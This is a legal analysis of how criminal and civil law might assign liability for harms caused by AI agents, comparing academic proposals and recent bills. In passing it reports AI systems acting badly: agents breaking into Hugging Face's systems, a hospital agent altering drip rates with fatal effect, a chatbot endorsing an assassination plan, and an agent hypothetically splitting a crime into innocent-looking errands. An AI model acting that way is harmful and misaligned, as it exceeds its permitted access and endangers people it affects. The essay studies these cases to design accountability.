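British judges have applied this test to several reversed burdens. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld a rule that makes employers prove they did everything reasonably practicable for safety. It reasoned partly that employers know what precautions they took and that the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. Both reasons would apply to an AI company facing a fine.

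A House of Lords ruling from 2004 is less encouraging for Slabe. It concerned a law against belonging to a banned terrorist organisation. To use the defence in that law, a member had to prove that he had joined before the ban and had not taken part since. The judges noted that the offence carried a maximum sentence of ten years and was broad enough to catch people who had done nothing blameworthy. They decided that the defendant need only produce some evidence for his defence, and that the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

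Blameless defendants could also be convicted of Slabe's offence, because the prosecution need not prove that anyone did wrong. British courts would probably accept the reversed burden of proof if only companies could be guilty and the only penalties were fines and orders to improve. They would be less likely to accept it if Parliament extended the offence to directors and allowed prison sentences. Parliament could also adopt the judges' solution from 2004. A company would then have to disclose its tests and safeguards to raise the defence, so prosecutors would get the evidence that Slabe wants them to have, and jurors would still acquit if they were in doubt.

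In the United States, whether a defendant can be made to prove that he took reasonable precautions depends more on how legislators word the offence. The Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that due process requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. But in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) it let New York require a murder defendant to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because the state had made this a separate defence and not part of the definition of murder. Congress could therefore define Slabe's crime as harm caused by an AI system and make reasonable precautions a defence for the defendant to prove. If Congress made carelessness an element of the crime, the prosecution would have to prove it.

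The *Patterson* court warned that this technique had limits but didn't say exactly where they were. Slabe also cites *United States v. Park*, the case of the supermarket president and the rodents, as an American precedent for separating conduct from fault. But *Park* doesn't support reversing the burden of proof. An executive who claims he was powerless has to produce some evidence of it, and the government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent the violation.

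### Counting the agent's conduct as the company's

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would change the rules of corporate attribution instead of creating a new offence. In a 2019 piece for Oxford Law Blogs, he objected that a company acting through an algorithm can look as purposeful as one acting through its staff, yet escape liability because an algorithm is not an employee.

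Companies answer for their employees because they control them and benefit from their work. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) applies the same reasoning to software. An algorithm's conduct would count as the company's own if the company had substantial control over it and sought substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include designing, monitoring and modifying the system, and being able to override it or shut it down. Diamantis thinks American judges could adopt this rule themselves, since judges created the one for employees.

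Uber plainly meets the test for the car that killed Elaine Herzberg. The test is harder to apply to a 2015 death at a Michigan car parts factory, where a robot entered an area it should not have been in and crushed the head of Wanda Holbrook, who worked there. Her employer benefited from the robot but apparently had not designed it, and may not have been able to modify or stop it. If the employer lacked that control, Diamantis would look for another company that had it. He admits that courts would need a lot of evidence to decide who had enough control, especially when several companies shared it. A simple rule would be easier to apply, but he expects that companies would rearrange their contracts to avoid it.

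This rule could fill the gap in hacking law that the July incidents exposed. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that a company that disabled an AI model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks might already be liable under the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that covers recklessly causing damage. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the unauthorised access must be intentional. Prosecutors could meet that requirement if a court treated the agents' break-in as OpenAI's own act and the agents' aims as OpenAI's intention.

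The 2021 article deals only with acts, so prosecutors would have to prove the company's fault separately. One way, which Diamantis proposes in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), is for the law to sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide. His *Employed Algorithms* (2022) goes further and would make a company liable for some algorithms as if they were human employees.

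Slabe calls the idea elegant but raises three objections. The American rule for employees ignores how careful the company was. Diamantis would infer a company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be difficult and expensive to prove. Finally, prosecutors would still have to fit an AI system's behaviour into the definition of an existing crime.

Diamantis does not appear to have replied in print, but *Algorithms Acting Badly* partly anticipates the objection about care. He separates acts from fault there because he agrees that the employee rule is a poor measure of a company's fault, and he recommends pairing his test with a better measure of fault. The objection is stronger against *Employed Algorithms*, where he wants prosecutors to use the existing rules for employees. Slabe's worry about patterns seems overstated for software, because experts can run an agent thousands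 of times to see how it behaves, which they cannot do with a human employee. Slabe's last objection is the most serious, since many crimes require a state of mind that software does not clearly have.

A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes a simpler version of the same idea. If an AI system behaved as though it had criminal intent, the law would attribute that intent to whoever was running it. OpenAI would be treated as if it had itself hacked Hugging Face, and a private individual who ran a Chinese model at home would be held responsible for whatever the model did. This makes the defendant easy to identify, but courts could convict a person of an intentional crime that they neither intended nor could have foreseen.

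### Singapore's options

In 2018, Singapore's Penal Code Review Committee outlined two possible offences as a basis for discussion. One would punish people who rashly or negligently created, altered or used a computer program and so caused a risk, even if nobody was hurt. The other would require anyone in control of a program to take reasonable steps to stop it once it had begun to do harm.

The duty to stop harm would suit AI agents well. A developer may be unable to predict what an agent will do, but once an alarm is raised, the developer knows something has gone wrong and can usually switch the agent off. In OpenAI's case, prosecutors could have focused on how staff responded to the warnings in June and July, provided some harm had already begun.

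The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) considers both offences without recommending either. Its main criticism is that neither specifies what counts as rash, negligent or reasonable, so developers might abandon useful products because they could not tell what was legal. The report suggests limiting any such offence to high-risk uses and writing more precise duties into legislation.

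For cases in which nobody seems to have been negligent, the report also considers a model from workplace safety law, under which the organisation best placed to prevent harm would have to take every reasonably practicable measure. Prosecutors would focus on those measures and would not have to prove exactly which fault caused the accident. One such case occurred in Singapore in 2017, when a train in automatic mode ran into a stationary one, injuring 38 people. A protective feature on the stationary train had unexpectedly been disabled, and investigators found no human error.

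Like Slabe's offence, this rule would place a heavy burden on the defendant, but the company would be guilty because it had neglected its duty, whether or not the harm passed a threshold. The report would reserve the rule for exceptional cases in which the danger is acute and the public strongly wants someone held responsible. It adds that legislators could enforce the same duties through civil fines or the loss of a licence, without a criminal conviction.

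### Users, hired humans and distributors

Slabe and Diamantis concentrate on companies, while Krook also considers people whom AI agents hire. An agent with a user's credit card can already pay strangers for physical work through online platforms. On one of these, RentAHuman, an agent advertised for someone to deliver a cold Pepsi to its user in Barcelona. Krook fears that an agent could divide a crime into errands, so that the driver, the locksmith and the courier would each see only a part that seemed innocent.

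He proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and offences requiring intent for people who knowingly get round an AI system's safeguards. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, and would also have corporate governance duties.

Strict liability seems harsh for the workers. A courier who carries a sealed parcel for an AI agent has even less control over the agent's plan than Rafaela Vasquez had over Uber's car, and is just as easy to find and charge. Under existing law, someone who unknowingly helps with a crime is generally innocent. Krook would limit liability to commonly known risks, which would protect some of these workers, but a court would have to decide which risks are commonly known when the technology changes every few months.

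In September 2026 Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, proposed punishing companies instead, with criminal penalties for any that own, control or distribute an AI product that participates in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that this would include companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Courts could impose heavy fines, order payments to victims, appoint a monitor or suspend the company's activity in Florida.

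Suspension would worry a large company more than most fines. Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend to be liable (The Capitolist, *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes*, 2026). He acknowledged that a company cannot go to prison, and said his office was examining how much executives had known about their chatbots' behaviour (Perry, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026). Florida's legislature cannot consider a bill before March 2027 unless the state calls a special session.

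The word "participates" would need a definition too. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the Replika app in 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." He was later caught with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Most people would call that participation. A chatbot that tells a burglar when a shop closes less obviously participates in the burglary. Without a fault requirement, the company might be guilty in both cases, and so might a firm that merely distributed the app.

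### Banning the conduct instead of punishing the harm

The offences that Slabe and Uthmeier propose would apply only after something has gone wrong, but other legislators want to prohibit certain AI systems in advance. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI.

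With a ban of this kind, prosecutors only have to prove that the developer built something the law forbids, not that the system hurt anyone or that the developer was careless. This makes sense for a danger so great that punishing someone afterwards would be pointless. The drawbacks are that a careful developer is as guilty as a careless one, and that guilt depends entirely on how the law defines what it bans. *Reason* magazine objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

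A narrower US Senate bill, the GUARD Act, would add a chapter on AI chatbots to the federal criminal code. As introduced in 2025, it would punish companies that offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it may draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide or violence. Like Italy's Article 437-bis, it would punish creating a danger, but it would require at least recklessness, whereas the Italian offence requires only gross negligence.

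Neither American bill would help much in the hospital case, because a scheduling agent is not superintelligent or a companion for teenagers. Nobody wants to ban scheduling agents, and the wrong was in how people released and supervised this one.

### Convicting the AI itself

Some scholars have considered putting the AI system on trial. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, has argued since 2010 that if an AI system meets the conduct and mental requirements of an offence, there is no good reason to exempt it. He treats knowledge as receiving and processing information, which software can do. He suggests deletion as the equivalent of a death sentence.

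In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch rejected convicting AI systems themselves, because they thought it would require radical legal changes and that smaller reforms aimed at people would work better. They did argue that a conviction could express society's condemnation and encourage developers to be careful, and that the law already punishes companies, which have no minds either.

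Most other writers agree with that conclusion. Diamantis points out that an algorithm has no body to imprison and no money to pay a fine. The Singapore Academy of Law doubts that punishment could deter or rehabilitate one. If the aim is to influence the people responsible for the system, a court can punish them directly. A court may well want a dangerous agent deleted, but it can order the company to delete it without convicting the software.

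### How the designs differ in the hospital case

| Proposal | What triggers it | Whose conduct or fault counts | Who must prove fault or care | What a court could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slabe | Harm above a threshold, caused by an AI system | The company that developed and deployed it | The company must prove its precautions | Convict publicly, withdraw a model, order reforms |
| Diamantis (2021) | Whatever the existing offence requires | The company that controls the system and benefits from it | The prosecution | Impose the existing penalties |
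| Singapore, 2018 offences | Negligently creating a risk, or failing to stop harm | Whoever created, used or controlled the program | The prosecution | Not settled |
| Singapore, workplace model | Failure to take reasonably practicable measures | The organisation best placed to prevent harm | Mainly the organisation | Impose criminal or purely regulatory penalties |
| Krook, for developers | Public harm or systemic risk | The developer, without proof of fault | Nobody | Not settled |
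| Uthmeier | An AI product's participation in a crime | Any company that owns, controls or distributes it | Not settled | Fine, compensate victims, monitor, suspend business |

In the hospital case, Slabe's offence would apply to the developer, which built and released the agent, even if its negligence was not gross. The death would exceed any sensible threshold. The developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions, and would cite its 200 trials, its honest manual and the approval step. The prosecution would point to the missing lock. The developer might well fail to persuade the jury, because it knew the agent had twice altered a drip's speed and had a simple remedy available.

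The hospital would apparently avoid criminal liability because it deployed the agent but did not develop it, which is odd given that its own manager removed the safeguard. Slabe could correct this by writing "developed or deployed", but every small business that used an AI agent might then have to prove its innocence after an accident.

Under Diamantis's test, the agent's conduct could count as that of both the hospital and the developer. The hospital monitored the agent, could shut it down and saved nursing time by using it. The developer designed it, could modify it and earned money from it. If the agent's conduct counted as the hospital's, the law would treat the hospital as having given the potassium at twelve times the prescribed rate, and perhaps as having known the correct rate, which was on its computers. Prosecutors would then have a much more direct case than one based on how managers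 had organised the ward.

The result would depend on how the court measured fault. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes treating an AI system as negligent if it causes injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same work. Suppose nurses make a fatal mistake once in every 100,000 drips and agents like this one make one in every 200,000. If each group handles half the drips, the combined rate is about one in 133,000. The agent's rate is lower, so it would not be negligent, even though a simple lock would have saved this patient.

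Under Slabe's offence, a court could therefore convict a developer for leaving out an obvious precaution, even if the developer's agent was safer than the nurses it assisted. Diamantis's 2025 standard would excuse that developer, but a court applying it could find a system negligent for hurting people more often than average, even if its developer had taken every reasonable precaution. Slabe's test is better for criminal punishment, because a good overall record does not excuse ignoring a known and easily corrected danger to life.

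## Why gross negligence, and not a lower or a higher bar?

Slabe's offence would make a company guilty of a crime for ordinary carelessness, whereas English manslaughter requires carelessness that is truly exceptionally bad. Some philosophers think even the English threshold is too low, because it lets courts punish people who never noticed the danger. Some American lawyers want a lower threshold, with AI developers paying for harm however careful they had been, though mostly as compensation rather than punishment.

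### Can people deserve punishment for a risk they did not notice?

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, two American theorists of criminal law, argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that people deserve punishment only for choosing to put others at risk without a good enough reason, and so not for risks they are unaware of. They imagine parents who put a small child in the bath just as their dinner guests arrive. The parents know that a child can drown, but they go downstairs for what they expect to be a moment, get caught up in hosting and forget the child, who drowns. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, the parents don't deserve punishment for forgetting, because once they forgot the child they were no longer choosing to take the risk, and nobody can decide to remember something while they aren't thinking of it. If they had realised that they might forget and had gone downstairs anyway,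 they could be guilty, but of recklessness.

Alexander and Ferzan also object to the "reasonable person" with whom courts compare the defendant. Someone who knew only what the defendant knew would have made the same mistake, while someone who knew everything would see no risks, because they would already know what was going to happen. The reasonable person must therefore know something in between, and Alexander and Ferzan see no principled way to decide how much. English judges faced this difficulty in *Rose*, where the result depended on whether the hypothetical reasonable optometrist had looked at the photograph of the boy's eyes.

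H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, had answered an earlier version of the argument in a 1961 essay, *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility*. His example was a railway signalman who goes off to play cards and forgets the 10.15 train. "I just didn't think" is a poor excuse from a man with a normal memory whose job required him to think. Hart proposed that a court should ask whether the defendant failed to take precautions that any reasonable person would have taken, and whether he could have taken them, given his own mental and physical abilities. If the answer to both is yes, it is fair to blame him, whatever was in his mind at the time.

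Alexander and Ferzan are most persuasive about the parents, whose lapse lasted minutes and could happen to almost anyone. Decisions about AI agents are usually more like the signalman's. A developer has months to prepare a release, colleagues to consult and written procedures to follow, and watching for danger is part of the job. Many of the worst decisions would also be reckless, since a manager who cancels all the safety tests generally knows the risk of skipping them.

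A recklessness standard would still let large companies escape liability too easily. If someone had died because of the attack on Hugging Face, prosecutors might have found no individual at OpenAI who was aware of the whole risk. Alexander and Ferzan's objection also has little force against corporate manslaughter, because a company has no memory that can lapse as the parents' did.

Hart's second question is a better reason for caution. English law does not quite require jurors to answer it, because they compare the defendant with a competent person in the same role. If a company put a junior engineer in charge of an agent's permissions without training her, she might be in breach of duty despite doing her best. Requiring gross negligence gives her some protection. Jurors can consider her inexperience when they decide whether her negligence was gross, as they should have been allowed to do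 for Dr Prentice, and a mistake that is truly exceptionally bad is usually one that even a beginner could have avoided.

### Should the law tolerate some risk from useful machines?

Gless and colleagues want to limit criminal liability for a different reason, which is that robots can save lives. They point out that 3,377 people died on German roads in 2014, mostly because of human error. Self-driving cars might kill fewer people, but they would still kill some. If manufacturers could be prosecuted even if they took the greatest possible care, they would stop selling the cars, and human drivers would go on causing deaths that the cars could have prevented.

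The law could protect makers by treating the harm as justified, as it does when someone injures an attacker in self-defence. Gless and colleagues doubt that anyone could explain this to someone hit by a runaway car. This is partly why they prefer to lower the standard of care, so that a maker who used the best available technology has done nothing wrong.

This tolerance would end quickly if a product kept malfunctioning. If a new car has occasional failures that its maker can neither explain nor correct, they think the maker must withdraw it or risk a conviction for negligent or even intentional homicide. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 1990 case about a leather spray. It largely upheld the convictions of managers who kept selling the spray after customers reported breathing problems, even though scientists had never identified the harmful ingredient. Likewise,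 a developer that received reports of harm from its AI agent could not use the agent's opacity to excuse further sales, because not knowing the cause is a reason to stop selling.

Gless and colleagues wrote mainly about Germany, where ordinary negligence is enough for a conviction. English law already leaves room for honest mistakes by requiring gross negligence. A jury should weigh an AI agent's benefits when deciding whether releasing it was reasonable, but a further exemption for useful agents would protect their makers twice for the same reason.

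### The Illinois bill to protect developers

In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which would have set the bar at recklessness for the largest AI disasters. The bill covered events in which an advanced AI model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model had to have done this either by contributing to the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would have been a crime if a person had done it.

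The developer of such a model would not be liable unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer generally had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a summary of its test results. The bill listed the subjects the protocol had to cover, but largely let the developer decide how much testing was enough.

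The thresholds would have had the strange effect that families could sue for negligence if a developer's carelessness led an agent to kill 99 people, but the developer could be immune if the same carelessness killed 100. The protection was not expressly limited to civil claims, so a developer might have raised it against a prosecution too. Involuntary manslaughter in Illinois already requires recklessness, so the protection would have made little difference to a manslaughter charge and would mainly have hurt people seeking compensation.

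*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and its rival Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said it backed the bill because the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anat Lior of Drexel University and Gabriel Weil of Touro University, law professors who study AI liability, were unconvinced. Lior said that the defendant's state of mind does not usually matter when an activity is highly dangerous. Weil objected that developers would get almost total protection in exchange for very little.

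The bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", but in May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", the bill's most controversial part (quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*). She said the company had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and had been silent about the safe harbour. That is hard to reconcile with the bill, since the safe harbour was its main provision and the publishing requirements were only conditions for getting it.

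On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the new law requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to hire independent auditors. But it gives individuals no right to sue, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*, so victims would have to rely on the state's existing law.

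Alexander and Ferzan's argument does not support a bill like SB 3444. They object to punishing people who did not notice a risk, but making a careless company pay for the damage it did is not punishment. If the company doesn't pay, the victims bear the cost.

### How much care is enough?

In an ordinary negligence claim, the developer has to pay only if it took too little care. The American judge Learned Hand, who also decided the case of the tugs without radios, suggested a way to work out how much care is enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An owner is negligent if he leaves out a precaution when

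B < P × L

Suppose the lock in the hospital case would have cost £200,000 and prevented every death of this kind, and a court would value a patient's life at £2 million. If nobody checks the agent's actions, the chance of a death before the next version is 30%. The expected loss is then 30% of £2 million, or £600,000, so the director should have paid for the lock. If nurses check every action, the chance falls to 5% and the expected loss to £100,000, so he could reasonably wait.

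His case therefore depends on what he should have expected hospitals to do. If there was an even chance that they would switch off nurse approval, the overall risk was 17.5%, midway between the two figures. The expected loss was then £350,000, and postponing the lock was negligent.

The formula shows where negligence begins but not where it becomes gross. A director who saves £200,000 at an expected cost of £350,000 has made a poor decision, but one a sensible person might have defended. If the lock had cost only £2,000, the expected loss would have been 175 times the lock's price, and a jury could much more easily call the decision exceptionally bad.

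English judges weigh the same factors, usually without putting numbers on them, and a company that writes the numbers down may find them used against it. In the 1970s Ford sent the American safety regulator an analysis of a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It valued each death at $200,000 and estimated the rule's total benefits at about $50 million and its costs at $137 million. The analysis covered vehicles nationwide and had nothing to do with rear-end collisions in the Pinto, but critics have used it ever since as evidence that Ford put a price on its customers' lives. Companies have to make such comparisons somehow, because no product is perfectly safe. It is worse to use figures that the company has reason to know are wrong, for instance by assuming that nurses will always check.

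### The case for liability without fault

Weil thinks negligence law examines too few of a developer's decisions. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he considers a driver who hits someone with a large SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it was reasonable to train and release a system that nobody properly understood.

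He would therefore apply a rule that American courts use for abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the harm that results, however careful they were. If developers had to pay in the same way, they would have a reason to consider every precaution worth its cost, including waiting another year, even if no judge would have thought to require it.

The rule normally applies only to uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil admits that applying it to a software project would be a substantial legal innovation. Applying it is easier to justify for training the most powerful models, which few companies do, than for using an AI agent to schedule drips, which may soon be as common as using a spreadsheet.

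Legislators could avoid that argument by writing the rule into a statute. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a model state bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm (Tsalidis 2026, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*). Keith Porcaro of Duke University also supports treating advanced AI as an unusually hazardous activity (*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). Congress may take up the subject too. In October, Representative Lori Trahan drafted a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

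Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability for compensation but would not use it for serious crimes. A conviction is supposed to condemn the defendant, and it would lose much of that meaning if courts convicted companies that could prove they had done everything right. He notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. He would accept strict criminal liability for failures such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit.

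He also compares AI with the transport of nuclear waste. Waste transport has one narrow purpose, so society loses little if strict liability discourages some of it, but society could lose a great deal if strict liability discouraged AI, which has many beneficial uses. This objection also applies to strict civil liability, but less strongly, because a careful developer can raise its prices to cover damages but cannot pass on the stigma of a conviction.

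### When the loss is larger than the company

Weil's rule works only if the developer can pay. Suppose a company worth £10 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing £1 trillion of damage. A precaution costing £1 billion would remove the danger. The expected loss to society is 1% of £1 trillion, or £10 billion, so under Hand's formula the precaution is worth ten times its price.

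But the company can't lose more than the £10 billion it has. Its own expected loss is 1% of that, or £100 million, which is a tenth of the precaution's cost. If its managers care only about money, they will release the model without the precaution. The result is the same under negligence and strict liability, because either way the company goes bankrupt and most of the victims get nothing.

Compulsory insurance would help a little. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests requiring it for advanced systems, and in a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026) he proposed that the required cover should increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. If the company had to buy £50 billion of cover, a fair premium would be £500 million. Together with the £100 million risk to its own assets, leaving out the precaution would cost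 it £600 million, which is still less than the £1 billion cost of taking it. No insurer could cover the whole £1 trillion.

For the part that nobody can insure, Weil would use punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose the same fault is also likely to cause ten minor accidents. If courts added £100 million of punitive damages to each, the company could expect to pay another £1 billion, and the precaution would become the cheaper choice. American courts can't easily do this today, because they generally award punitive damages only for especially bad conduct and limit the amount. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* calls for two main reforms: strict liability and a change to these limits on punitive damages. The method also depends on minor accidents happening before the catastrophe, since otherwise the punitive damages come too late to prevent it.

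These limits have led to a dispute about how much to rely on lawsuits. Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability after the event inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, especially because society relies on developers to find the dangers of their own models. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are doing this. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), US senators were discussing a similar idea in September 2026, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

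Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replied to an earlier version of Ramakrishnan's argument. Weil considers liability the most direct remedy because he sees the basic problem as developers imposing risks on other people without paying for them. He is probably right about harms that a company can afford, since regulators often know less than developers about which precautions are worthwhile. But Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for a loss a hundred times what the company is worth, because the company could pay only a small fraction of it.

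### What victims can already claim

In England, most victims have to prove negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 covers harms that nobody caused deliberately. It is not binding, but lawyers expect courts to take it seriously. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. In the hospital case, the developer had seen two altered drips and the manager had read about them, so the patient's family should have a good claim against both organisations.

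The Taskforce is more protective of developers whose systems other people misuse. It thinks these developers are unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or they had the power to stop the misuse and failed to use it when they should have. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable. A court can also reduce the damages if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a warning, but it can't reduce them to nothing on that ground.

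Liability without fault exists in England mainly under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers defective products. According to SCL, the Taskforce thinks the Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical object. The hospital installed the agent as separate software, so the family would probably have to prove that someone was careless. They would not have to prove this if the agent had come built into an infusion pump. The Law Commission is reviewing these rules.

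The European Union has already removed that distinction. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software comes inside a device or over the internet. The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

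Someone injured by a defective AI system will have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules would help a family who could not find out why an agent had changed the speed of a drip.

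The directive is less strict than Weil's rule because it requires a defect, and an AI system can cause harm without being defective. Manufacturers also have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can exclude this defence. The developer in the hospital case could not use it because its own engineer had found the fault. Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

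### What a charge of gross negligence adds, and what it misses

A criminal charge does not depend on the victim's willingness to sue. Slabe points out that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which made commercial sense for a smaller company. A bereaved family may also settle because they need the money or cannot face a trial. Prosecutors can still bring a case after a settlement, and the evidence then comes out in public.

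The size of the company doesn't limit every criminal penalty either. A company that causes a £1 trillion disaster can pay no more than it has, but a director who helped cause it can also go to prison, which insurance can't prevent. That prospect may or may not make directors more careful. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, US senators from both parties have called for both civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI.

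Gross negligence is a reasonable threshold for convicting people of manslaughter as long as victims have an easier route to compensation. A lower threshold could send the director in the hospital case to prison for a decision that many competent managers might have made. A higher one would protect a manager who had all the warnings but gave them no thought.

The biggest weakness of the gross negligence standard is that the *Rose* rule protects directors who never order any tests. Under strict civil liability, ignorance would not help the company. It would owe the family of someone killed by its agent the same amount whether it had tested the agent 200 times or never, and the tests might have prevented the death.

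## Does the threat of prosecution make companies safer?

AI companies have faced too few prosecutions for anyone to measure whether the threat changes how they behave. The closest evidence comes from laws that punish employers after deaths at work. The UK's 2007 Act has applied since 2008, a South Korean law has applied since 2022, and every Australian state now has such a law.

### Few British convictions, mostly of small firms

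The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 prosecutions between 2011 and 2023, which ended in 29 guilty verdicts and 11 not guilty. The busiest year was 2015, with eight convictions, and there were no cases in 2018 or 2019. Holder (2024) reports in *DEADLY OVERSIGHT* that the totals had reached 43 cases and 32 convictions by June 2024. Holder, who had campaigned for a tougher law, recalls that campaigners projected about 45 cases a year, which is more than prosecutors completed in over 13 years.

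The government had forecast 10 to 13 extra prosecutions a year. Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, considers this an unfair benchmark because deaths at work have since fallen to about 145 a year. The forecast assumed that 3% to 4% of such deaths would lead to a charge, which would now mean only four to six prosecutions a year. She counted 42 prosecutions in the decade to April 2021, including those in Northern Ireland. The old law had done worse, with eight convictions out of 30 companies charged.

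The Act has made much less difference to large companies, although the old law's failure to reach them was a main reason for passing it. Roper found that 86% of the 29 companies convicted by April 2021 had a turnover of £10 million or less. Only one, CAV Aerospace, was large, with a turnover of £73 million. Five of the 13 failed prosecutions were of large organisations, so prosecutors convicted only one of the six they charged. Roper puts this down partly to large organisations being able to spend more on their defence. One NHS trust spent nearly £500,000, more than some convicted companies earned in a year. Prosecutors may also drop the manslaughter charge in return for a guilty plea to a health and safety offence, which is easier to prove.

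The average fine in Roper's cases was just over £300,000, and the highest was £1.2 million. The lowest was £8,000, for a road-sweeping company with £12,000 in assets. According to Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017), the judge said a company with a larger turnover would have paid closer to £1 million. Fines have risen since. Among the recent cases Kingsley Napley lists, Greenfeeds' £2 million is still the highest, followed by £1.75 million for Ward Recycling in 2024.

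Directors have faced less risk of conviction than their companies. In 13 of the 25 cases that led to convictions up to April 2017, prosecutors had charged individuals with gross negligence manslaughter, but a director or manager was convicted of it in only two. In several of the others, including that of Lion Steel, whose employee fell through a factory roof, prosecutors dropped charges against directors when the company pleaded guilty. Directors have less reason to worry about future accidents if they can end their own prosecution by having the company plead guilty and pay a fine.

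Deaths in British workplaces fell from 0.84 per 100,000 workers in 2006/07 to about 0.45 in the later 2010s. But they had been falling since the 1970s, and fewer people now work in dangerous industries. Roper thinks the Act may have helped continue the trend but that its deterrent effect is essentially impossible to calculate.

### Why no NHS trust has been convicted

Prosecutors have charged two NHS trusts with corporate manslaughter, and neither was convicted. The first case concerned Frances Cappuccini, who bled heavily after a caesarean section in 2012 and died. The judge stopped the case before the jury could consider it, because the evidence did not show that senior management's arrangements were a substantial part of a gross breach that had caused her death.

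The second concerned Alice Figueiredo, a patient at Goodmayes Hospital in London, who suffocated herself with a bin bag in 2015. In the previous five months she had got hold of bin liners on the ward 18 times. After a seven-month trial in 2025, the jury acquitted the trust of corporate manslaughter but convicted it of a health and safety offence, which did not require proof that the trust had caused her death.

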